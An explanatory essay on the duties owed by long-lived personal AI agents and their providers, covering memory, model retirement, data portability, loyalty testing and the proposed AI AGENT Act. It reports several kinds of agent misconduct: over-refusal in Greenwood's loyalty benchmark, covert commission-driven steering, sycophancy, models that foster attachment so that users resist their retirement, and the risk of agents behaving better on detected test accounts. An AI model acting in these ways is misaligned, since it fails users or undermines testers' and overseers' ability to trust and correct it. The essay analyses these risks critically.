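If Ana loses capacity, the agent's authority to act for her is also in question. Under the traditional common law, an agent's power to act ends when the principal loses capacity, which is why people sign lasting powers of attorney. Ana needs to name someone to instruct the agent when she can't, and to review that choice after the divorce. Capacity also fades gradually and differs from one decision to another. She may be unable to weigh up a mortgage but still able to choose where to spend Christmas, so the agent shouldn't treat one confused conversation as the end of her right to decide.

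### Predicting what she would have wanted

Most people never write a directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Relatives then have to guess, and *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which they guessed wrong about a third of the time.

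In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying large numbers of people to build a statistical predictor that would estimate a patient's wishes from facts such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that a decision about one patient should reflect that patient's values, not those of similar people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), and returned to the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the P4 as a language model trained further on the patient's own digital traces, such as social media posts.

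Ana's agent would have far better material than her social media posts. It might well predict her choices better than her sister could, and sparing her sister some of the burden would be a benefit. But Ana wrote six years of messages as a married novelist, then as a woman in the middle of a divorce, and perhaps later as a teacher. A model trained on all of them may describe a person who never existed. If the agent had helped to form her opinions, its predictions would also partly reflect its own influence. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that predicting what a patient would have chosen does not show that carers ought to do it. Even a perfect predictor would therefore not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser.

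The agent should therefore give Ana's representative evidence rather than a verdict. It could supply the dated passages in which she discussed illness, including those that conflict, and leave out the quarrels with her husband. It can do more good earlier, while Ana is well. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours digital tools that help people make these choices themselves. The agent could ask Ana whether she wants to turn her midnight remark into a proper document, and bring that document back to her every few years.

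### When should the agent forget?

Even when Ana is healthy, she needs some protection from what the agent recorded about her years ago. One technical remedy is to give recent evidence more weight. Suppose the weight of each entry halves every year, so an entry from six years ago counts 1/64 as much as one from today. If Ana mentioned wanting to become a novelist 200 times that year and has said three times this week that she has given it up, the old ambition still outweighs the new decision, by 200/64 ≈ 3.1 to 3. In a large memory store, repetition can outweigh a recent and considered decision. Keswani and colleagues add that this kind of weighting suits real changes of mind but not random ones, so the agent has to tell the two apart.

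A better rule would depend on the kind of entry. A new address should replace the old one. The agent should date each wish and stop relying on it after a year or so unless Ana has repeated it or acted on it. After a divorce, a bereavement or a new job, the agent should ask sooner whether her wishes still hold. Standing instructions should last until a review date she chooses. The agent's inferences about her character should expire first, since she never stated them and may not know they are there. If she says plainly that she has changed, her statement should outweigh any number of older entries.

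Deleting everything old would have drawbacks. The agent recognised the signs of Ana's depression only because it remembered a similar month two years earlier. Old wishes are also the best evidence of whether the agent has been steering her. If it overwrites "wants to finish the novel" with "likes crime series", nobody can later trace how she got from one to the other. The provider could move lapsed wishes to an archive that Ana can read but that the agent doesn't use in ordinary work, and open it only for purposes she has approved, such as comparing her health over time. A court could demand the archive too, so she should also be able to erase it completely.

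If Ana does give up the novel, the agent should keep the manuscript, because she wrote it and may want it back. It should stop asking about chapter twelve.

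## What is owed when the agent is changed, replaced or shut down?

Ana could keep her account for six years and use a dozen models in that time. Her provider can change how the agent behaves, replace the model behind it or close the service, and Ana may want to leave.

The American Bar Association's model rule 1.16, which Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.16* follows, requires a lawyer who stops representing a client to take reasonable steps to protect that client. These include giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, handing over the client's papers and refunding unearned fees. Doctors have a similar duty not to abandon a patient who still needs treatment.

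Some duties continue after a relationship ends. Model rule 1.9, as printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.9 Duties to Former Clients*, bars a lawyer from acting against a former client in the same or a closely related matter without that client's written consent. In an example from the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer who drafted a contract for one client may not later try to cancel it for another. The lawyer must also keep the former client's secrets.

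Most of this carries over to Ana's provider. It can give her notice, hand over her memory store, refund the rest of her annual subscription and keep her secrets after she leaves. It shouldn't switch the agent off three days before her financial statement is due at the divorce court. Only the rule about acting against former clients needs adapting, because Ana's husband may use the same provider. The provider should have to keep her memory store separate from his even after her account ends.

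The lawyers' rules depend on everyone being able to tell when the relationship has ended. If Ana's provider replaces the model overnight, she keeps her account and her memory store, but she may feel that someone else is answering her messages.

### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half its users treat their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play for users worldwide without warning, and companions that used to flirt with their users began replying "let's change the subject".

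De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721). The first figure rests on only four posts, and upset users may have been more likely to post, so the rise can't show how many people became ill. But the distress was serious enough for moderators to put up links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

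De Freitas and colleagues then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. If the update made their companion cold, they rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if the company let them go back to the old version. If the update changed nothing, the offer to go back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. In another experiment, an update that only improved the companion's command of language raised mourning from 14 to 21. So a provider can't assume that users will experience an upgrade as an improvement.

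Ana's agent is a general assistant, so the withdrawal of GPT-4o is a closer precedent. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

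On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. It explained that newer models had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it, usually for work. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence about the protesters than about ChatGPT's users in general.

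In August users had no chance to prepare, while in January they had 15 days. Fifteen days is long enough to save some favourite conversations, but short for someone who has built a business around one model's behaviour.

### The assistant that argues back

Lange's duty of candour explains what was wrong with the sudden changes. The duty starts at sign-up, when the agent should not promise more than the provider will maintain. An agent that tells Ana it will always be there misleads her if the provider can retire it next month. Later, the provider must announce important changes in advance, give reasons that users can assess, and allow a reasonable transition. Replika's update clearly failed to meet these requirements, while OpenAI's January announcement came much closer.

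Lange uses an invented case to argue that candour isn't enough. A provider changes its assistant to push back on requests more often because it believes this is better for users, even though it expects them to use the assistant less. It announces the change beforehand and gives its true reasons, but the update overrides instructions that some users had set themselves.

Lange thinks the provider has breached its duty of good faith, because it used its power over the assistant on grounds that users never authorised. Lange thinks so even though the provider isn't disloyal (it expects to lose by the change), hasn't neglected any known harm and has hidden nothing. Suppose Ana has told her agent to correct her grammar and leave her tone alone. After the update, it questions every sharp email she writes to her husband. The advice may be sound, but Ana had already decided that she didn't want it,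 and the provider overruled her.

The best reply to Lange is that providers must be free to correct a harmful model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Some users probably enjoyed the flattery, but asking each of them for permission would have been absurd. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If that is right, giving attached users a veto would protect the models that most need replacing.

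Lange allows changes that the law requires, and changes that prevent abuse or protect minors or third parties, as long as that is the real reason for them. Replika could use this exception to justify its age checks, but less easily to justify removing a feature from adults outside Italy. His exceptions don't cover protecting adult users from themselves unless the law requires it. The other duties he describes cover most of this gap, because he regards flattery as a breach of candour and expects a careful provider to act on harm it detects. The provider therefore owes its users the correction of a sycophantic model. In his hypothetical case, nobody has evidence that the old assistant was hurting anyone.

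So the provider should have to show evidence of harm, not just an opinion about how people ought to live, before it overrides what users have chosen. The warning about attachment doesn't remove that burden. If a provider treated every protest as a symptom of attachment, it could dismiss them all, including complaints about broken workflows, which don't seem to be symptoms of anything. If the provider thinks a blunter assistant is better, it can offer one as a setting, much as OpenAI did with warmth.

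Lange goes too far when he writes that developers have no authority to impose new designs on people who enrolled under earlier ones. Taken literally, this would oblige a provider to run every old model until its last user left. Elsewhere he accepts that the duties don't forbid all revision. A provider should be able to retire a model because it costs too much to run, if it gives users notice and makes their own instructions work on the replacement.

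### Taking the memory store elsewhere

If Ana dislikes the new model, she may want to move to a rival. A lawyer's client can take the file, but American states disagree about what the file includes. Goldberg Segalla's *Case Closed* describes an "end product" approach, under which the client gets letters, contracts and court papers but not the lawyer's notes, drafts or research. Most states give the client nearly the whole file. Applied to the agent, the narrower rule would give Ana her novel and her messages but not the agent's inferences about her. The broader rule suits an agent better, because she can't correct a wrong inference she has never seen. As with records for a court, the export should mark which entries are inferences.

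Current tools don't make that distinction reliably. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a process much like Gemini's, in which the user prompts the old assistant to list what it has learned about them. Claude then extracts what it considers important. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so the days of Ana's mother's clinic might be lost. Ana also has no easy way to tell what the old assistant left off its list.

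Gemini can import whole conversations as well as a summary, in files of up to 5 GB, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. In spring 2026 Google didn't offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, so if Ana moves her old chats, her unpublished novel could end up in a training set.

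Unfinished work is harder to move. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), by Earendil, a software company that builds tools for agents, criticizes model providers for increasingly returning material that only they can read, such as encrypted reasoning and condensed context. It proposes that a user should be able to export the session, cut off the old provider, and have a new provider continue the work. If Ana switched agents during negotiations over the house, the new agent might have all the emails but not the reasons for the last offer.

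A better export is also more dangerous to keep. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) calls a portable profile "a portable dossier". If Ana saved hers on a shared laptop, her husband could read six years of messages. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that lets people choose which conversations to take. It runs on the user's device and uses keywords and patterns to flag sensitive subjects. It would probably flag "antidepressant" but miss a message about viewing a one-bedroom flat. It also requires some technical skill, so providers should build this kind of selection into their own exports.

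Without a usable export, Ana might stay with an agent she knows is disloyal. Suppose she discovers that it has been steering her purchases, at a cost of $320 a year (the earlier $8 on each of 40 purchases). Teaching a new agent about her life would take 40 hours, which she values at $20 an hour. Then:

cost of leaving = 40 × $20 = $800

time to recover it = $800 ÷ $320 a year = 2.5 years

If she looks only two years ahead, she will stay. An import that cut the work to five hours would reduce the cost of leaving to $100, which she would recover in under four months. The cost of leaving grows with the memory store, so the provider can take more from her before she goes. According to earlier research that Wu cites, users of online platforms who can't move their data also lose bargaining power when prices or services change.

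The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that AI companies may go back to using people's own data to keep them from leaving. The Initiative has drafted a common format for exporting AI conversations, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. Such a format would help Ana leave, but only after she had noticed the steering.

### Forgetting and the duty to remember

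When Ana leaves, she will probably want the old provider to delete its data about her. In Europe, the right to erasure covers personal data generally, so it should include inferences, with exceptions for purposes such as legal claims. The right to move data to another provider is narrower, and regulators read it as excluding inferences. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see a company's inferences about them, but the state's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which may not include inferences.

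Deleting an inference achieves little while the agent can draw it again from Ana's calendar and searches, and an instruction not to draw it would itself record the secret. While she remains a user, a broad setting such as "draw no conclusions about my relationships" is safer. When she leaves, the provider has to delete the underlying messages too. If it trained a model on them, the model may retain traces. Regulators can require companies to delete models as well as stored files. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

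Ana also has an interest in being remembered. Suppose the provider tidies the agent's memory and deletes the record of her nut allergy, and the agent then orders her satay with peanut sauce. The provider invited her to rely on the agent's memory, so it shouldn't delete something important without telling her. Similarly, doctors have to keep records for years because later treatment may depend on them.

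Gaertner observes that a friend "forgets, misremembers, and checks in", while a log does none of these. A friend's forgetting can be kind, but nobody can rely on it. Ana should be able to decide whether her agent forgets. The duty to remember exists for her benefit, so she can release the provider from it, and a request to be forgotten should normally be honored. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that for some people, such as activists who might have to hand over a phone at a checkpoint, it is safest if the agent remembers nothing.

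The choice is harder when the record is evidence. If Ana deletes messages that her husband's lawyer has already demanded, a court may punish her. Deletion can also help the provider, because the memory store may contain the only proof that the agent steered her. The provider should offer her a complete copy before deleting the store, and it shouldn't encourage her to delete anything while she has a complaint against it.

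### When the provider fails or is sold

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held data from about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy had warned that it might sell their information in a bankruptcy. Officials in several states urged people to delete their data, and about 1.9 million asked the company to do so. More than two dozen states went to court, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell genetic data. The court appointed Neil Richards, the co-author of the proposed duty of loyalty, to report on the privacy risks. In June a judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

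The outcome was better than many customers had feared, but it depended heavily on who bought the company. If an agent provider failed, the highest bidder might be an advertising firm. Balkin's principle that duties run with the data would bind that firm to the promises Ana's provider had made. A stronger protection would be to treat the memory store like money held in trust, which a bankrupt trustee's creditors normally can't take. Courts don't generally regard personal information as the customer's property, so this would probably need legislation.

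Lawyers who sell a practice follow a useful procedure. Under the American Bar Association's model rule 1.17, they must write to every client, who can then take the file elsewhere. If a client doesn't respond within 90 days, the lawyer may presume consent. That presumption is risky for a memory store, because people ignore emails from companies. Immediate deletion would be risky too, since Ana might be ill and the store might hold the only complete copy of her novel. If she doesn't reply, the provider should lock the store so that nobody can use it, try to reach her again, and delete the store after a fixed period.

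### When the user dies

If Ana dies, the agent loses its authority to act for her and should stop sending messages in her name, but it should still protect her secrets. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), prosecutors wanted a lawyer's notes of a meeting with Vincent Foster, a White House official who had since died. The Supreme Court held that attorney–client privilege survives the client's death, partly because people may speak less freely if they expect their secrets to come out afterwards. The same reasoning supports a lasting duty of confidentiality for an agent, though not a legal privilege.

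Data-protection law is less help. The European regulation doesn't cover dead people's data and lets each country set its own rules. Most American states have adopted a model law that lets people say who may see their digital accounts after they die. Without the dead person's consent, an executor can usually get a list of that person's electronic communications but not the contents. Legislators wrote the law with email in mind, and it isn't clear how it applies to an agent's stored inferences about someone.

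The provider should ask Ana, while she is alive, who should receive the agent's records after her death, and let her give different people different parts. Her sister might need the notes about their mother's care, and her executor will need the records of her debts and lease. The late-night conversations should go to nobody unless she has named someone. If her relatives ask for an agent that imitates her, the provider should refuse unless she agreed to one, because she confided in the agent to get help with her own life.

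If she left no instructions, the provider should lock the store, give the executor what the estate needs, and delete the rest after allowing enough time for any legal claims. The manuscript belongs with her other papers, and whoever inherits the rights to it can decide whether anyone else reads it.

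## How could the duties be built in, tested and enforced?

If Ana's provider promised to keep her secrets, ignore its commissions and delete her late-night messages after her death, she would have almost no way to check whether it had kept its word. Engineers have to turn such promises into software, outsiders have to test it, and a court or regulator has to act when it fails.

### Building loyalty in

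*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out six steps for an organisation that owes fiduciary duties and carries them out through software. An auditor can use the same steps to check a finished system.

1. **Context:** decide which setting the system works in, and what its purposes, roles and norms are.
2. **Identification:** decide whose interests the system serves. Ana is a principal, while her landlord and the provider's advertisers are not.
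3. **Assessment:** work out what is in those people's interests within that setting.
4. **Aggregation:** if the system serves several people, decide how to balance them.
5. **Loyalty:** make the system pursue those interests, and add specific rules, such as collecting no more data than a task needs.
6. **Care:** decide how much caution the setting demands, and check what the system assumes when it has little information.

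The order of the steps matters because each answer limits the later ones. A pension adviser's software has one context, so its designer can settle the first step quickly. Ana's agent works in half a dozen contexts in a single morning, so its designer would have to repeat the steps for each kind of task, then decide which memories the agent may carry from one to another.

How a provider combines its users' interests matters because a single update changes the agent for all of them. Benthall and Shekman borrow a rule of impartiality from trust law. The provider may make a change that helps some users more than others, but it may not choose who gains out of self-interest or favouritism.

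Assessment is harder. A designer could learn Ana's interests from her behaviour, her stated preferences, or measurements of her well-being. Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary precisely when they can't act in their own interest, so software that copies their behaviour will copy the problem. One example is impatience, which economists represent with a discount factor, β, between 0 and 1:

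value = benefit now + β × (benefit next month) + β² × (benefit the month after) + …

Suppose a purchase on credit is worth 10 to Ana this month and costs her 2 in each of the next eight months. If her past spending fits a monthly discount factor, β, of 0.5, she values the future payments at only about 2.0 today, and she buys. An agent that kept her tastes but used a β of 0.95 would value the same payments at about 12.8 and advise her not to buy. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary system might give this kind of advice. But somebody has to choose 0.95, and a provider that chose it without telling Ana would be deciding for her how much she ought to care about the future. The agent should show her the eight payments and let her decide.

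Sometimes the law can supply the standard. American trustees must invest as a prudent investor would, whatever their own views of the market. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule", based on research into addiction and well-being, under which a company would be negligent if it treated time spent in its app as proof that users were benefiting. This would give courts a more definite standard than "best interests". They say their proposed steps may be necessary for complying with the law but are never sufficient.

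*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) offers a shorter list of criteria, written with Siri and Alexa in mind. Designers should remove clear conflicts of interest and prominently disclose any that remain. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's goals, and users should preferably be able to adjust the balance between goals such as price and privacy. The system should also explain its decisions and track where its data came from.

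Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have the system learn users' values from the choices they make. That is risky for a long-lived agent, because it may influence the choices it learns from. At eight in the evening, Ana may choose another episode of a series that the agent put in front of her. Their advice about how the provider should make money is better. They think its income should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them, so they favour subscriptions or including the assistant in the price of a phone. They worry that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can pay for them.

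*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) applies fiduciary design to the conversation. An agent would disclose a conflict of interest at the top of the relevant message and ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation. But Ana would see that question several times a day for six years, and would soon stop reading it. The agent would do better to ask when she starts a new kind of task, or when it is about to save something unusually sensitive.

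### The rules companies write for their models

Much of an agent's conduct comes from rules that its developer writes and trains it to follow. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to care about users' long-term well-being and not to encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for users, but may not make it work against them, for example by having it harmfully deceive them or illegally collect their data.

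Anthropic places some things above the user's wishes, chiefly human oversight of AI. It also tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight in its advice, except that Claude should consider legal, financial or reputational harm its own conduct could cause the company. A lawyer who softened advice to protect the firm's reputation would have a conflict of interest. Anthropic narrows the exception by asking Claude to be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else, so Ana should still get a straight answer if she asks whether her subscription is worth the money.

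OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from adopting OpenAI's revenue as a goal of their own. It also tells them to avoid sycophancy and to support users' ties with other people. But its chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI and businesses above the user's. So the ban on pursuing OpenAI's revenue doesn't clearly stop a travel company from telling the model to favour its sponsors, as the companies in the flight experiments did.

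Both companies' rules govern the model's behavior, but each company's handling of the memory store is governed by its privacy policy and the law.

The company can also rewrite the rules. When a change affects users who already rely on the system, Lange would have the company record its reasons, keep them for later review by users and regulators, and give the affected users a say where feasible. This seems a modest request, because a company changing how its model treats millions of people presumably has a reason and could write it down.

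Training a model on good rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them in new situations. Benthall and Shekman say a duty of care might require a designer to fix this kind of failure. Testing can help, but if a provider trained its agent on a published loyalty test, the agent could score very well without becoming more loyal to Ana.

### A test of loyalty

Daniel Greenwood built such a test for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) writes the duties into a contract and checks whether the agent keeps them, which avoids the question of whether an agent is legally a fiduciary. The contract lists duties to act, be loyal, take care, obey and disclose. A second file sets the user's limits, such as approved shops and a $200 cap on each purchase.

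The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. In one, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent's company earns a 3% commission on Samsung models. In another, a customer asks for a refund on day 31, when the shop's policy allows 30 days but state law requires 60. Seven automatic checks test for particular behaviour, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before buying or let a commission influence its choice. A language model, GPT-4o, then compares the whole answer with a description of a good one.

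In April 2026 Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with the contract's duties and the user's limits in its instructions. The model passed GPT-4o's final judgement in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. It also passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios and the commissions check wherever it applied.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The commission check applied to only three scenarios. The confirmation check gave a pass whenever there was nothing to buy, so the agent passed it in one scenario by refusing to recommend a restaurant. In another scenario, the model should have disclosed the company's links to sellers but disclosed none, and GPT-4o still gave its answer 0.5 out of 1, which counted as a pass.

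The failures are more informative. In all seven, the agent refused to do something that Greenwood thought it should have done. Asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with particular sellers. It gave a hungry user much the same answer, although it knew that the user was vegan and liked quiet places. It had read a limit on purchases as a limit on everything. (One of the seven is debatable, since the agent refused to produce a credit report on a named man, and he might well be grateful.)

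Greenwood describes this as a tension between the duty to act and the duty to stay within the user's authority. A model told a great deal about its duties tends to treat refusal as the safe choice, even though refusing can also fail the user. If Ana asks for help with a letter to her bank and the agent declines because debt is sensitive, she has to deal with the debt alone. Greenwood recommends giving the agent an explicit duty to carry out tasks within its authority, with examples. The file of limits should also state that a spending cap doesn't apply to questions.

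Greenwood acknowledges several limits of the test. He wrote the scenarios to exercise particular duties, so they don't represent ordinary use, and he hasn't measured how much GPT-4o's judgements vary between runs. A language model may also overlook faults it shares with the model it is judging. The test doesn't include hidden instructions planted by outsiders, or check whether an agent is still loyal after fifty turns of conversation. It also used GPT-4o-mini in place of a complete agent with tools and a memory store.

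### What a short test can't show about six years

Even a perfect score on a short test is weak evidence about a long service. If an agent passes all of *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 47 passes with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.2%. At that rate, Ana's agent could mishandle about 15 of her 240 purchases over six years. After only three passes, the number behind the commission result, the bound is 63%. Keeping her six-year risk of a leak below 5% requires a rate of no more than one leak in 30,000 tasks, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 90,000 tests without a failure. These calculations also assume that the tests are a fair sample of her life, and the 47 scenarios are not, because they were chosen.

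Testing more scenarios would reduce that uncertainty, but the results would still apply to only one version of the agent at one time. Over six years the memory store grows, the provider replaces the model, advertisers change, and Ana changes her mind about her novel, so an agent that gave her good advice in its first month may flatter her in its fifth year.

A tester can imitate some of this by giving an invented user one, three and then six years of history, and asking the agent the same question each time. If the advice gets worse as the history grows, the memory system is probably at fault. The provider should repeat the test after every major update and publish the results. Invented histories can't show how an agent changes a person, though, because invented users don't grow lonely or lose interest in reading. Only a study that follows consenting users for years could show that, and the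 provider would have retired the original model before the study ended. The study would still be worth doing because it could show which kinds of design cause harm.

A provider that knows which accounts belong to testers might also make its agent behave better on them. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Outside testers therefore need accounts that the provider can't identify as test accounts, and investigators need access to the provider's own records.

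### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released in June 2026. It is partly a competition bill. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* traces it to his ACCESS Act of 2019, which would have made large social networks let people take their data to rivals. The new bill would make online platforms with more than 50 million American customers open their services to agents that users choose, and in return those agents would owe duties to their users.

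Under the June draft, an agent would have to protect its user's data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records of its actions for the user to see. It could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It could hand its authority to another company's system only with the user's specific permission, and that system would owe the user the same duties.

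The draft's limits on data help Ana most. The agent could collect, use and share her data only as reasonably necessary for the services she had delegated, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or "any other secondary commercial purpose". No contract or consent could waive these limits. They are stricter than the rule Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, which would allow other uses with informed consent. Under the draft, a provider could not use her memory store to choose advertisements even if she had clicked "accept".

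The loyalty rule needs better drafting. It forbids benefits to "the custodial user agent", the draft's name for the software, but the provider collects any commission. The ban on foreseeable harm would cover a dishwasher that cost Ana $8 in value, but not a secret commission on the machine that suited her best anyway. Fiduciary law's no-profit rule forbids such a commission. The agent must also follow her directions and avoid foreseeable harm, and these duties can conflict. If she tells it to accept her husband's poor offer, it must either disobey her or foreseeably harm her. A cautious provider would probably make the agent refuse, which is the same fault Greenwood found.

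Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' new interfaces. They could register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate them within 180 days. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless the FTC produced evidence that it didn't. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. The draft gives users a way to complain to the FTC but no right to sue.

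The bill would also treat someone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. If Ana hosted OpenClaw on her laptop, she would have to register with the federal government before the agent could use a platform's agent interface on her behalf. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, notes that the bill doesn't address agents that operate the user's browser and appear to be the user. Many agents already work that way, so it is unclear how many agents the duties would cover. The firm adds that the bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction and, for example, books a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

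Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The official record for the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed it. The introduced version keeps the main duties, the ban on waiving them and the FTC register.

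### Who could catch a disloyal provider?

| Route | Who could detect a breach | Who could bring a case | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fiduciary law | The user, if something looks wrong | The user | Compensation, or the provider's gains |
| Duties promised in a contract | The user, or outside testers | The user | Compensation for loss |
| The FTC's current powers | FTC investigators | The FTC | An order to stop |
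| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The FTC, certifiers, platforms, or users who check their records | The FTC | Fines and removal from the register |
| EU data-protection law | National authorities, or people who request their data | Authorities, individuals and some non-profits | Fines, orders and compensation |

Courts could act soonest, since Marks thinks they can already apply fiduciary law to these companies. If the provider had steered all 240 of Ana's purchases, she would have lost $1,920, but a court could make the provider hand over the $3,600 it had earned in commissions. She would first have to suspect the steering, though, and then pay a lawyer more than either sum. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would work, because breaches of loyalty are invisible by design and usually cost each person little. A class action would spread the legal costs, but the provider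 could argue that its agent had advised each member differently.

A contract could make the duties clearer. In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that none expressly accepted duties of loyalty or care. The companies mostly use these terms to warn users not to rely on the output and to limit their own liability. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept a limited role as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm may need that to protect its clients' privilege. An agent provider could accept similar duties to Ana, but only if she could afford to choose that provider, and only if the promises were part of her agreement and not just the provider's advertising.

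The FTC can demand a company's documents, so it doesn't have to wait for Ana to notice anything. To investigate disloyalty, it would need to ask what the provider rewards its agent for and who pays when the agent recommends something. The FTC has power over unfair and deceptive practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that its 2024 cases against AI companies mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer". A provider that advertised an agent as working only for the user while secretly taking commissions would be a fairly ordinary deception case. If the provider had promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, meaning substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to a great many people can count as substantial harm.

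The FTC's main weakness as an enforcer is its limited power to make companies pay. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of suing directly to recover consumers' losses. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the act breaks a specific rule. Warner's draft would allow such fines by treating a breach as a violation of such a rule. The maximum penalty was a little over $50,000 per violation in 2025, so a breach affecting 10,000 users would expose a provider to more than $500 million, though a court could order far less.

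European law is strongest on what a provider does with the memory store. A provider must have a lawful basis for using personal data, collect it for specified purposes and take no more than those purposes require. National authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher. Anyone whose data the provider holds can also sue for compensation, including for distress, so this is the only route in the table that clearly gives Ana's mother a claim of her own.

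The same law is less useful against bad advice. If Ana let the agent use her card statements to choose a dishwasher, and it chose the one that paid a commission, the main wrong is the choice, not the use of her data. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 came closer to a duty of loyalty. As Benthall and Shekman explain, it required companies that pass people's data to other businesses to act in those people's best interests, and barred them from using the data for anything else. But the Act was written for these intermediaries, and an agent that uses Ana's data to do her errands is not obviously one.

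### Three levels of government action

Genasci Smith and colleagues want standards bodies, regulators and Congress to act together, and they add three measures to their duty of loyalty. The first is a digital identity for agents. An agent often logs in with its user's password, so a bank can't tell the two apart. A verifiable credential would show the bank that the agent acts for Ana, which company runs it, and that she has allowed it to read statements but not to move money. The credential should be short-lived and limited to a task, since a permanent identifier would give other companies a new way to track her. Warner's bill would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop such credentials, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it would not require registered providers to use them.

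They also want a federal privacy law that limits agents to the data each task needs and covers both the collection of data and its later transfer between companies. They would make providers report serious incidents to the FTC, such as an agent that deletes a user's emails against instructions or books an expensive partner hotel.

These measures would help most with breaches that leave a visible trace. A credential would show that Ana's agent had entered her bank account without permission, and the FTC would learn from an incident report how it happened. Neither would reveal that the agent had ranked a dishwasher too high, because the agent would have acted within its authority and Ana would have no complaint. The provider might not know about the ranking either, unless it had checked for such errors.

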